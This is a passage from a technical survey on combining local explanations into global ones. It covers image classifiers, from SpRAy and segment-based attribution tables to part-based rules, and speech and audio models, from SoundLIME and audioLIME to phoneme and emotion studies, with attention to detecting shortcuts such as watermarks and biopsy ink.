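Both of SpRAy's discoveries stayed in roughly the same place from picture to picture. Hinns and Martens argue that if a watermark moved around, SpRAy would probably return a separate cluster for each position. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the classifier relies on one small spot in each of three photographs, so that each heatmap has a 1 in one cell of the grid and 0 elsewhere:

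| Pair of photographs | Distance between heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Tag at bottom left, tag at bottom right | 1.41 |
| Tag at bottom left, hoof at bottom left | 0 |

SpRAy would separate the two tags and group the first tag with the hoof. The split between upright and wide horse pictures is probably a mild case of the same problem, since resizing pictures of different shapes to the same grid changes where the tag falls. A coarser grid would merge nearby positions but still separate opposite corners. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with only 5×5 cells.

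SpRAy gives its groups no importance score, so a group that mixes two things can't distort one. But the person inspecting the group may name only the more obvious of the two, such as the hoof. Splitting a shortcut across several groups also makes it easier to miss. If a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, spread evenly across the four corners, each corner's group would contain only about 5% of the pictures.

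## Does giving image regions names solve the problem?

Names solve the matching problem that positions and clusters solved badly. If a second model outlines the watermark in every photograph and labels it "watermark", the watermark's influence goes into the same row of a table wherever it appears. An analyst can then average the influence of each name over thousands of pictures. But the table can contain only things that the second model, or the person instructing it, has a name for. The approach therefore works much better for checking a suspected influence than for finding one nobody suspected.

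### Better outlines without names

Outlining image regions well is a separate task from naming them, and two methods do only the outlining. Both use Segment Anything, which divides an image into whole objects and parts without labelling them.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced quickshift with Segment Anything and called the result DSEG-LIME. They explained a classifier's predictions for 100 photographs, highlighting at most three regions in each. Removing the highlighted regions changed 72 predictions with DSEG-LIME and 33 with quickshift. DSEG-LIME's highlighted areas were larger, which makes a change more likely, but only 39 predictions changed with another standard algorithm whose areas were nearly as large.

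Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept* (2023), computed Shapley values for the same kind of regions. For each of 200 photographs, three graduate students picked the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three students picked Explain Any Concept's explanation for 137 photographs and LIME's for 3. To save time, the method imitates the network being explained with a smaller one that reuses its final layer, so it needs access to that layer as well as to the network's inputs and outputs.

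Whole objects are clearly easier for people to interpret, but that isn't evidence that a model relies on them. Neither method records that region 4 in one photograph and region 9 in another are both guitars, so the weights are as hard to combine across photographs as LIME's.

### One region, chosen in advance

The simplest way to use names is to pick one. Doctors often mark the site of a skin biopsy in ink, and a network that learns diagnoses from photographs may learn to use the ink. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, trained a second network to outline ink, then averaged the saliency of the inked pixels. For a photograph $X$ whose inked pixels are $A(X)$, the score is

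$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{p \in A(X)} g_p(X),$$

where $g_p(X)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$. Averaging $m(X)$ over all the photographs with one diagnosis gives a single number for that diagnosis.

This assumes that saliency is on the same scale in every photograph. It helps that some methods produce pixel values that add up to the model's confidence, but Pfau and colleagues note that methods based on altering the input don't guarantee this. As an alternative that doesn't depend on scale, they measured the share of each photograph's most salient pixels that lay in the ink.

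In their 12,563 photographs, ink appeared with 48% of moles, 58% of melanomas and 76% of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). They also built a training set in which ink appeared with 66% of the cases of every diagnosis, so that ink could not help predict the diagnosis. In a network trained on this second set, the variance in ink saliency between diagnoses was 0.003 instead of 0.007, but the difference was not statistically significant.

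Two further checks are more convincing. When the researchers replaced everything except the ink with a flat colour, the first network kept its original diagnosis for 52% of the photographs, while the second switched to "Other", a sensible answer when no lesion is visible, for 79%. Ink saliency was also related to mistakes. As the researchers included cases with more saliency on ink, the first network's accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and fell for the remaining diagnoses. This is what one would expect if the network treated ink as evidence for the first two conditions. The relationship was less dependable over all diagnoses together, where some combinations of saliency method and averaging rule did not predict errors.

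The direction of the bias is odd because ink was less common with melanoma and seborrheic keratosis than with most other diagnoses. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark skin pigment. If so, the ink scored highly because of its colour, but readers cannot tell that from a score for "ink".

Hinns and Martens object that a score of 15 for one region is informative only when compared with the score of another region, such as the lesion, or of another model. Someone must also already suspect that ink matters.

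### Counting the edits that change a prediction

Naming everything in the picture supplies the missing comparison. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, used a segmentation model with 133 labels, such as "rock" and "river", to divide each picture into named regions. They edited one region at a time and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. The score of a name is the number of times this happened:

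$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[S_{ij} \text{ has the name } l \text{ and } y(x_i^{(j)}) \neq y(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is region $j$ of picture $i$, $x_i^{(j)}$ is the picture with that region edited, and $y$ is the predicted class. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any black box.

One test used an action classifier whose training photographs of climbing all showed natural rock, while the test photographs showed indoor walls. The classifier was right on 99.4% of the training set and 21.4% of the test set. Hinns and Martens blurred each region in the training photographs and found that rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed answers for climbing, followed by trees with 11.7%. "Person" fell below the table's 4% cutoff. An analyst could have found this shortcut using only the training photographs.

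Rarer shortcuts bring back the trouble with common and rare words. For a classifier of horses and zebras, the researchers pasted watermarks onto a tenth of the horse pictures in the training set, or about one in twenty of all the pictures:

| Region | Share of all pictures where editing it changed the answer | Share of its appearances where editing it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
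| grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
| watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

The watermark ranked last among the seven names that passed 1% when counted over all pictures, but first when counted per appearance. The second ranking left out names that occurred in fewer than 20 pictures, so one-off names could not reach the top.

However, the watermark's lead over "banner" is tiny, and a reader who didn't know about the watermarks might have investigated banners first. The two figures also come from different edits, because the researchers used a generative model to paint over the watermarks but blurred the other regions. They point out that blurring snow or still water may change very little, so "snow", at 16.0%, may have scored too low. LIME has the same weakness when it fills a smooth patch with its average colour.

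More drastic edits cause different errors. When Hinns and Martens used a generative model to replace the water around rowing boats with grass, a well-known image network's output changed for about 70% of the water regions. But in at least one picture the generative model had also altered the rowers' faces and added text to the grass, so some of the changes in output may have had little to do with water.

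Because the watermarks share a name, their position no longer matters the way it did for SpRAy. One can still look for a pattern by splitting the row by position. In a version with watermarks in all four corners, the corners accounted for 29.6%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 22.2% of the changed answers, which the paper describes as a slight preference for the left side. Those percentages would fit a total of just 27 changed answers (8, 7, 6 and 6), so the preference could easily be due to chance.

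### Segment Attribution Tables

A frequency table doesn't count an edit that leaves the predicted class unchanged, even if the edit lowers that class's probability from 0.99 to 0.6. Many pictures therefore contribute nothing to the table. In their 2025 paper, Hinns and Martens replaced the edits with saliency maps, which give every region a score in every picture. They call the result a Segment Attribution Table.

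Let $A_p$ be the saliency of pixel $p$, let $M_{ip}$ be 1 if the pixel belongs to region $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_i$ be the number of pixels in the region. The table lists

$$|\bar a_i| = \left|\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_p M_{ip}\,A_p\right|.$$

This is Global Saliency's average, computed for every named region, with the sign removed at the end. Because the sign is removed only after averaging, positive and negative values cancel. If half of a region's pixels have a saliency of +0.04 and the other half −0.04, the region scores 0 and ranks below a region with +0.01 throughout, which scores 0.01. Hinns and Martens intend this, since it ranks noisy regions lower. But, as with SP-LIME, the table no longer shows whether a region counted for or against the class.

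Dividing a region's total saliency by its area favours small regions. Suppose a watermark covers 1,000 pixels with a saliency of 0.01 each, and the sky covers 50,000 pixels with 0.001 each. The watermark's score is ten times as high, although the sky's total saliency is five times as high. This bias is useful for finding shortcuts, because watermarks and hospital markers are small. The tables also record each region's total, so a user can compare it with the score.

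Pictures do not all contain the same things, so the method needs a rule for missing regions. It offers two:

- **Relative aggregation** averages a region's score over only the pictures where the region appears.
- **Absolute aggregation** gives the region a score of zero wherever it is missing. If the user is averaging ranks instead of scores, a missing region gets the rank after the last one, so in a picture with eight regions it ranks ninth.

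In one of the paper's tables, the relative scores were 0.0135 for "watermark" and 0.0051 for "mane". Every zebra image in that test had a watermark. If watermarks had been rare, absolute aggregation could have ranked "mane" first.

Hinns and Martens tried the tables on a standard network's predictions for 100 photographs of Chihuahuas. They asked ChatGPT for twelve regions typical of the breed, edited the list to keep only regions a segmentation model could find, and had such a model outline them. The eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the order, but Hinns and Martens warn against concluding much from this, because all six used the same outlines and absolute aggregation ranks any region low if the segmentation model often fails to find it.

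### What the tables found

For the action photographs, Hinns and Martens compared two classifiers with the same design. They trained one on the biased training set. For the other, they added some of the test photographs, which had different surroundings, and randomly cropped and flipped pictures. The person was more important to the less biased classifier in all three reported actions (climbing, diving and fishing), and the importance of rock, water and sea generally fell. Even so, "person" ranked first in only one of the six tables.

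A comparison like this cancels some errors, since both classifiers are given the same pictures and outlines, but not differences in scale. Pfau and colleagues found that two of their networks had clearly different saliency values even though their confidence levels were indistinguishable. The tables for the action classifiers compare average saliency, so a change in the order of the regions is more reliable evidence than a change in their scores.

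In the watermark experiment, the researchers varied the strength of a shortcut by training a series of networks with different shares of watermarked zebras. They placed the watermarks in random corners of the zebra pictures and made a table for each network. The watermark's influence became clear once 15% of the zebras had one, but the effect on accuracy became clear later. At 25%, a network's accuracy on clean and on watermarked test pictures still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The gap eventually grew to 50 points, when a network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse. Over the same range, the watermark's average rank among the twelve regions improved from about 2.3 to 1.5.

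Detecting a shortcut at 15% is useful, because the copyright tag in the horse example appeared in about a fifth of the pictures. But the comparison with accuracy makes the tables look better than it should. A network that used only the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked test set, so only the zebras in that set can have had one. A watermark on a zebra cannot raise the score of a network that already recognises zebras, but pasting watermarks onto the horses could have revealed the shortcut earlier. The researchers had also put "watermark" on the list of twelve regions themselves, in place of "neck".

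We can learn little about LIME from these experiments, because all of them used saliency methods that need access to the network's internals. Hinns and Martens write that any kind of heatmap would work, including LIME's, and nothing in the formula prevents this, but the result would measure something different. LIME gives a patch one weight for the effect of the whole patch, and its map repeats that weight at every pixel, so the average no longer shrinks as the patch grows. This would remove the bias towards small regions, but also some of the sensitivity to watermarks. One could also use the named regions as LIME's components, which would give each name a weight directly. So far, only the frequency tables show that naming regions works for a true black box.

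### Copying part names from a few pictures

Segmentation models are weakest where a classifier's task is specialised. Few of them can separate the breast of an albatross from its belly. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, instead had people label the parts in a small share of the pictures and copied the labels to the rest. For their collections of birds and cars, the share was 15%. The procedure has four steps:

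1. For each unlabelled picture, it finds a labelled picture that looks similar, preferably with the animal or car in the same pose.
2. It matches the centre of each superpixel to a point in the labelled picture and copies the name found there, such as "beak" or "wing".
3. It searches for minimal sufficient sets of superpixels. A set is sufficient if the classifier's score stays above 90% of the original when everything else is blurred, and minimal if no smaller part of it would do. One picture can have several such sets.
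4. It translates each set into part names, picks the combination that explains the most pictures, sets those pictures aside, and repeats until every picture has an explanation.

A minimal sufficient set resembles an anchor, but it only has to be sufficient under one alteration, blurring everything else, while an anchor must hold under many random ones. The last step is a greedy set cover, closely related to how SP-LIME chooses documents.

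Step 3 needs only the classifier's outputs, while the matching in step 2 compares features from the inner layers of an image network. Rathore and Tadepalli tested this matching on 158 kinds of objects and animals whose parts people had already outlined, and it named 84.28% of the superpixels correctly. That is good for so little labelling, but if the errors were independent, a combination of three superpixels would have all three names right only about 60% of the time.

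Rathore and Tadepalli also wrote rules about the arrangement of parts. For one kind of bird, "head and body" might cover 19% of the pictures, while "head above body" covers 54%, because the second rule includes cases from several combinations of parts. On the birds and cars, such rules covered more pictures than lists of parts did. But they didn't test how the classifier would respond if a head were moved below a body. Blurring leaves every part in its place, so the rule may only reflect that birds in photographs are usually upright. They also removed the background from these rules because they said it offered no meaningful insight, although the background was the whole explanation for the wolf classifier.

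### Rules about objects, and questions in plain language

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, applied the same search to photographs of rooms and streets in which people had already named every object. They raised the threshold to 95%. For "bedroom", the most common explanations were the bed alone (26% of pictures), the bed with a wall (25%), and a wall with the background (7%). The bed-and-wall explanation means that for a quarter of the pictures the bed alone was not enough. In ordinary logic this explanation would be redundant, since any picture with a bed and a wall has a bed.

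Twenty such combinations covered about 85% of the classifier's decisions on new pictures of a class. However, covering a class is easier than telling classes apart. One rule for "bedroom" is just "wall", which would also fit most living rooms. Vasu and colleagues put the rules for all the classes in one list and used it to predict the classifier's answers. The predictions were right for about 75% of the scenes, but for only 50–53% of the pictures in a second dataset, with parts of animals and vehicles.

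A complete set of rules for a large dataset can run to thousands of lines. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the explanations in a database and lets people ask about them in plain language. It should help answer questions such as whether a model relies on background snow to recognise wolves. A small language model translates the question into a database query, the database counts the matching explanations, and a language model puts the result into a sentence. When asked which objects appear with a sculpture in living rooms, GLARE answered that a wall did in 80% of cases and a sofa in 60%, and displayed three of the 15 pictures behind those percentages. The answer reads like a fact about living rooms, but the database records which objects mattered to the classifier.

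Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model on 50,000 artificial questions of 24 types. On new questions of these types, 95.2% of its queries returned the right result, against 74.4% for a set of hand-written rules. It did nearly as well (89.6%) on a second dataset with different object names. On questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, it was right only 35.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% on casually phrased questions and zero on those with double negatives.

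These failures are hard to notice. The model still produced a query that ran for 99.3% of the unfamiliar questions, often by falling back on the closest type of question it had learned. The user then gets a fluent answer, with figures, to a different question. All these scores measure only whether GLARE retrieved the right explanations, so even a perfect query will give a false picture of the classifier if the explanations misrepresent it.

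### Things without a name or an outline

Somebody has to choose the names. The 133 labels in the frequency tables didn't include "watermark", so Hinns and Martens gave that word to a second segmentation model. Newer models remove most limits on vocabulary. *SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) outlines whatever matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and its training data covered four million different labels. But a user still has to supply the phrase, and someone who has never thought of watermarks won't ask for them.

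Adding a row for unlabelled areas can warn the analyst that the named regions miss something. In the climbing photographs, Hinns and Martens put every area without a label into a region called "unrecognised", which accounted for 5.4% of the changed answers, more than "stone wall". Tables built from a list of twelve regions could similarly report how much influence falls outside all the outlines. If that share were large, the analyst would know to examine those parts of the pictures, but not what to look for.

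The segmentation model also makes mistakes, which carry over into the table. In the horse and zebra pictures, it often labelled zebras as horses, so the "horse" row mixed the two animals the classifier was supposed to distinguish.

Colour, texture and layout are properties of regions or of whole pictures, and have no outline. In an artificial test, Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit a background colour that depended on the digit, and the network they trained learned to use that colour. Shifting the background to the next digit's colour changed the network's answer every time, so the frequency table had one row per digit, "background, 100%", without the word "colour". The researchers knew that colour was the reason because they had changed nothing else. For the sepia photographs, the table would not even identify a region, since the tint covers the whole picture.

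Some features that networks compute are even more abstract. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes two in an image model, labelled "Despair" and "Yawning animal", that each respond to several distant parts of a picture at once. A segmentation model could outline the animal or its mouth, but the explanation would divide the feature's influence among regions with other names.

Well-chosen edits can recover some of these properties. For example, once a model has outlined the snow behind a wolf, another model can replace it with white sand in a thousand pictures. This would help to show whether the classifier responds to snow or to pale ground in general, but a person still has to think of using sand.

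## Why are explanations of speech and other audio hard to combine?

Unlike a written text, a recording doesn't come divided into parts that recur in other recordings. Words and phonemes (single speech sounds, such as the "d" in "dark") do recur, but at different times and in different voices. Sounds also overlap, and a tone of voice has no particular place in a recording. Researchers have combined local explanations by instrument, word and phoneme with some success. They have had less success with emotion and apparently none with accent.

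### Waveforms and spectrograms

A recording starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 or more per second. A single measurement means nothing to a listener, so methods like LIME need much larger components. Many audio models take a spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. A spectrogram is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Software makes it by cutting the waveform into short windows and measuring how much energy each window has at each frequency. For example, one widely studied singing detector receives 1.6 seconds of music as a grid of 115 time steps by 80 frequency bands.

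A spectrogram looks like a picture, so the image version of LIME can be run on it, but a superpixel could contain parts of two instruments without containing all of either. A voice and a drum that sound together can both add energy to the same cell of a spectrogram, whereas each pixel in a photograph shows only one of two overlapping objects. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, add that a single note often appears as several separate stripes rather than one connected patch.

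Spectrograms have one advantage over photographs because a given row stands for the same frequency in every recording. But the columns stand for time, and the same moment in two recordings can contain quite different sounds, which makes their explanations hard to combine.

### Blocks, coughs and instruments

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) adapts LIME to music. Its method, SoundLIME, divides a recording into stretches of time, bands of frequency, or blocks of time and frequency, and then follows the same steps as LIME.

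Mishra, Sturm and Dixon used SoundLIME to compare a decision tree and a random forest that detect singing in one-second clips. In two clips, the singing lasted 400 milliseconds. SoundLIME cut each clip into ten slices and listed the three most influential. Five of the six slices listed for the forest contained singing, but only two of the six listed for the tree did, which is about what random choice would give. The tree had classified both clips correctly, and they suspected that it was responding to the onset of instruments. Two clips are too few to establish this, but they show how a time-based explanation can lead researchers to suspect it.

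Dividing a recording into slices of equal length can cut a sound in half. In *CoughLIME*, Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller (2022) explained a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs, and cut each recording at its quietest points so that each component would contain a whole cough. To test the explanations, they compared how the model's answers changed when they removed the most important components first and when they removed components at random. The gap between the two resulting curves covered 19.5% of the graph with this method, 13.3% with stretches of time and 9.4% with frequency bands. However, these components are hard to match across recordings, because the number of coughs varies and one patient's second cough needn't correspond to another's. Wullenweber and colleagues left global explanations to future work.

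Music can be split into better components. *audioLIME* (2020) uses source separation, software that splits a song into tracks such as voice, drums and bass. It removes a component by remixing the song without that track. The longer study by Haunschmid and colleagues used four to six tracks, which gives at most 64 masks. The method can try them all, which eliminates the random differences between runs. Every song also has the same named components, so an analyst can add up the weights for "drums" across songs as easily as the weights for a column in a table.

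Haunschmid and colleagues tested this with a musical version of the husky and wolf experiment. They trained networks to tell guitar music from piano music, using clips in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The networks were right 99.9% of the time on similar clips, but only 12.6% of the time when the drums accompanied the piano instead. When the networks labelled these piano clips "guitar", drums had the largest weight in the explanation in more than 99% of cases. The choice of separation software made almost no difference.

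This is the clearest success in combining audio explanations, but drums were already one of the tracks the software produces. Haunschmid and colleagues mention an earlier music-genre classifier that benefited from sound below 20 Hz, which people can't hear and a table of instruments wouldn't include.

They also explained the tag "Hip-Hop" for 478 three-second clips from six songs and found that vocals contributed most. The weights don't show whether the tagger responded to the rhythm of the voice, its timbre or something else. This problem is worse for recordings of one speaker, because the voice is the only source.

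### What silence or noise does to the model

When part of an audio input is removed, something has to replace it, and the model responds to the replacement. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) used SoundLIME with five different replacements to explain a neural network that detects singing. For seven of eight clips, no component ranked among the three most important under all five replacements. Many models also rescale their spectrograms so that zero is a middling value, and replacing a quiet passage with zeros can then make it louder.

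To find the best filling, they constructed clips with singing in exactly three of ten time slices, and kept the 656 in which the network detected it. They then checked whether SoundLIME's top three slices were the ones with singing:

| Filling | All three slices right | At least two right |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the clip | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the clip | 7% | 63% |

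If three slices were chosen at random, all three would be right in less than 1% of clips, and at least two would be right in 18%. So the explanations contain information with any of these fillings, but they usually include at least one wrong slice. The network had not trained on spliced clips like these, which may have lowered all the scores.

García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced entire recordings with the kinds of filling used to mask audio, such as silence or noise, to test how models classify the filling itself. They used 1,100 clips and three classifiers that score 527 kinds of sound. Given silence, two classifiers ranked "Silence" first and the third ranked "Music" first. Noise usually produced "White noise" or "Static". When they filled each frequency with its average level, one classifier's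 top answer was "Mains hum" for 857 of the clips.

They then filled only parts of each recording and tracked all 527 scores. Between 41% and 77% of the change was at right angles to the straight line between the original's scores and the filling's, so a half-filled recording's scores were not simply halfway between the two. A half-filled recording of a dog might get a middling score for "dog" and also a raised score for "buzzer". LIME fits its surrogate only to the score for "dog", so it would miss the second change. The model may be treating the altered copy as a new sound, though this doesn't prove that the weights for "dog" are wrong.

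As with photographs, filling each recording with its own average gives each a different starting point, which makes weights hard to compare. With this filling, the classifier that usually answered "Mains hum" tended to answer "Sine wave" for recordings of owls. The weights for an owl and for frying food would then measure differences from two different sounds. The average filling did best at locating singing within a clip, but silence may be better for combining clips because it is the same for every clip.

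### Explaining phonemes and whole transcriptions

A speech recogniser, like a language model, outputs a sequence, in this case of sounds or words, so one must first choose a number to explain. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) explained one phoneme at a time. They silenced parts of a recording and recorded 1 if the recogniser still produced the phoneme at the same place in its output, and 0 if it did not.

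They used TIMIT, a collection of American English recordings in which linguists have marked the start and end of every phoneme. This allowed them to test whether an explanation pointed to the right stretch of sound. All 630 speakers read the same sentence, and the study compared three versions of LIME:

- **Plain LIME** silences segments marked by the linguists, which last 78 milliseconds on average, anywhere in the recording.
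- **LIME-WS** silences these segments only inside a window that slides along the recording, and leaves the rest intact.
- **LIME-TS** also uses a sliding window, but with equal slices of 70 milliseconds, so it needs no linguists.

| Where the phoneme's own segment ranked | Plain LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 49% | 86% |
| In the top three | 62% | 76% | 96% |
| In the top five | 67% | 83% | 97% |

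A random ranking put the right segment in the top three at most 12% of the time. The sliding window probably helps because silencing a distant sound reveals little about a phoneme. But LIME-TS also had an easier test than LIME-WS, because nearly 40% of the phonemes spanned more than one slice and an explanation counted as right if it included any of those slices.

The scoring also assumes that the evidence for a phoneme lies within that phoneme's segment of the audio. Recognisers can also use neighbouring sounds, so an explanation that ranks a neighbouring sound first may be faithful to the model and still count as wrong.

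To explain a whole transcription, someone must first decide what counts as correct. Wu, Bell and Rajan tried two scores in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023). One was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "I'd like an apple" and the recogniser returns "I like apple", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. The other score used a language model to compare the meanings of the reference and the transcription. They then applied a threshold to each score to label the transcription "correct" or "incorrect".

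They used LIME and two other methods to explain how three recognisers transcribed 100 recordings. Each method searched for a small set of 32-millisecond frames that was enough to keep the transcription correct. When they allowed no word errors, one method kept 92% of the frames on average, which is too many to explain much. Its explanations for different recognisers shared 98% of their frames, but two random selections of that size would share about 92%. When they used the looser test of comparing meanings, the method they considered the best compromise kept 56% of the frames, with 74% agreement between recognisers.

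Even a small set of frames doesn't show which sound led to which word. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) builds on SPES, a method that silences regions of the spectrogram and measures how the probability of one piece of a word changes. The paper combines the pieces into words and explains why the model chose one word over another. But according to *Listening with Attention* (2026), speech recognition still lacks a widely adopted method whose explanations are faithful, precise in time and tied to individual pieces of the output.

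### Errors with a known cause

Outside speech, it is often unclear which part of a recording an explanation should highlight. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, solved this by deliberately causing errors, so they knew what the explanation should highlight. They first drew shapes on spectrograms until a singing detector reported singing where there was none. LIME highlighted the shapes, and its fidelity score ($R^2$) was fairly high.

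They then used adversarial attacks to reverse the detector's classifications with changes too slight for people to notice. They divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks and used LIME to select the three most important. If these blocks had caused the error, applying the attack to them alone should also have reversed the classification. This worked in only 21–53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the error.

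A stricter test used only clips for which changing one particular block was enough to cause the error. LIME ranked that block first in fewer than half of these clips, though a random guess would have been right only 5% of the time. The fidelity score was slightly higher on average for the right explanations than for the wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily, so even a high score doesn't show that an explanation is right.

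The test is somewhat unfair to LIME. LIME removes everything in a block, including the music, so it may be right to give a block with real singing a larger weight than the block where a slight change changed the decision. But a person investigating errors wants to know what changed the decision. If LIME usually ranks something else first, a summary of a thousand misclassified recordings could also miss the cause.

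### Lining up words and phonemes

A fixed slice of time can contain different words for different speakers. If two people say "turn up the heat" at different speeds, the second slice may contain "up" for the faster speaker and the end of "turn" for the slower one. Averaging the explanations for the second slice would mix the two words, much as averaging over superpixel 17 mixes snow in one image with an ear in another.

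The phoneme study largely avoided this problem because everyone read the same sentence and linguists had marked the segments. Wu and colleagues could count which segments mattered most for a common error, in which the recogniser replaced the vowel of "her" with that of "too". The three segments that came up most often were all near the eighth for women, while two of the three were near the 34th for men. This difference mainly reflects where the error occurred. The error was possible at two places in the sentence, and 64% of the women's errors were at the first, compared with 47% of the men's. Counting the errors in the transcriptions would have shown the same difference without any explanations.

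When recordings contain different words, software can match each recording to its transcript and mark where each word begins and ends. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) uses these word boundaries to explain models that interpret spoken commands. The method silences one word at a time and measures the drop in the probability of each predicted label. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action "increase" by 0.55, and silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by almost 1.

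They then averaged the scores of each spoken word over a test set of 3,793 recordings, separately for each predicted class. Most of the associations made sense, such as "newspaper" with "bring". But the model associated "pause" with both "decrease" and "deactivate", which a developer could investigate.

Aligning words in this way reduces the problem to the one for written text, including its difficulties with rare words and changing contexts. It also discards how the speaker said the word, so a cheerful "fine" and an irritated "fine" would be averaged together.

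Phonemes vary even more, because their sound depends on the speaker and on the sounds around them. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify. Formants tend to be higher in women's voices than in men's, so averaging importance across speakers at fixed frequencies would blur the pattern.

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, avoided this problem by measuring the formants in each recording. They used SPES to find the most important 3% of each spectrogram, then checked how often each formant fell within it. The averages were 65–74% for the lowest two formants, which do most to distinguish vowels for human listeners, but about 47% for the third and 29% for the fourth. The lowest formant fell within the most important 3% more often for men (71%) than for women (65%).

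They applied the same idea to consonants by measuring the frequency with the most energy. That frequency fell within the important region 48–76% of the time for hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", but only 8–29% of the time for "f", "v" and the two "th" sounds, whose energy is more spread out. For consonants such as "t" and "k", the release of air mattered more than the near-silence before it.

This is the most informative summary by phoneme so far, and it fits what phoneticians know about human hearing. However, SPES forms its components from regions of similar energy, and formants are by definition high in energy, so this choice may account for some of the match. Fucci and colleagues also used only the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that the recogniser transcribed perfectly, so their results don't show what goes wrong when it makes a mistake.

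Similar summaries could help explain detectors of fake speech. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) transcribes a recording, aligns the phonemes with the audio and averages the importance scores within each phoneme. But the scores come from Grad-CAM, which needs the model's gradients, so the method can't explain a black box.

### Tone, emotion and accent

An angry tone can run through a whole sentence, and removing one part leaves it audible everywhere else. Suppose LIME cuts a recording into ten slices, and a model answers "angry" with certainty whenever at least three of them remain. If all 1,024 masks count equally, the weight of a slice is the share of "angry" answers with that slice minus the share without it:

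$$\frac{502}{512} - \frac{466}{512} \approx 0.07$$

All ten slices get this same small weight, although the tone fully determines the answer. As with the sepia photographs, lining up the slices of different recordings wouldn't help, because no slice stands out in any recording.

Frequency bands are a partial alternative, since they cover the whole recording and mean the same thing for every speaker. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) divided speech into eight 1 kHz bands and averaged LIME's weights over ten recordings per emotion, for two kinds of model and three collections of acted speech. For the models based on a neural network, frequencies below 3 kHz contributed most to "angry" and "sad".

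These averages didn't carry over well to other recordings. Hjuler and colleagues found that the weights differed significantly in 4 of 12 tests comparing the two kinds of model on the same collection, and in 15 of 24 tests comparing the same kind of model on different collections. With only ten recordings per group, the tests could easily have missed further differences, so the other results are weak evidence that the weights agree.

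The bands also can't isolate pitch. Hjuler and colleagues put the normal pitch of human voices between 90 and 255 Hz, all of which lies in the lowest band. A large weight on that band would not show whether the model responded to a high voice, a low one, or a change between the two.

Pastor and colleagues took a different approach to such properties and edited the whole recording. They raised or lowered the pitch, changed the speaking rate, and added noise or echo, though they did not vary loudness. The score of a property is the model's original probability minus its average probability after the edits. Each recording gets one score per property, so there is nothing to line up. These are the averages for the spoken commands:

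| Edit | Action | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Echo | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Faster speech | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower speech | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lower pitch | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Higher pitch | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The scores depend on how strong the edits are. Loud enough noise would drown out any command, so the score of 0.59 shows that the model is sensitive to noise, not that it normally relies on the background. The low scores for pitch are desirable, since the pitch of a command shouldn't change its meaning.

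Pitch should matter much more for emotion, but the paper gives no such averages for its emotion model. Words do seem to explain less of that model's predictions. When Pastor and colleagues kept only the most important words and silenced the rest, the probability of the predicted emotion fell by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.16 for the commands.

A speaker's voice can also influence translation when a model chooses between masculine and feminine word forms. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) scores each region of the spectrogram by how much masking it shifts the model towards one form over the other. Masking the most important 1–20% reversed the choice in 37–47% of examples. The study then examines which frequencies and words matter, using only the explanations from those examples. Confirming explanations this way is a good safeguard, but it leaves out more than half of the examples,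 possibly including those in which the cue is most spread out.

No one seems to have published an attempt to combine local explanations for accent. An accent affects many phonemes as well as rhythm and melody, so neither a table of phonemes nor a single edit would capture it. One could convert recordings to another accent and measure the change in the model's output, but the conversion software would have to leave the rest of the voice unchanged.

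## Can explanations be built from concepts from the start?

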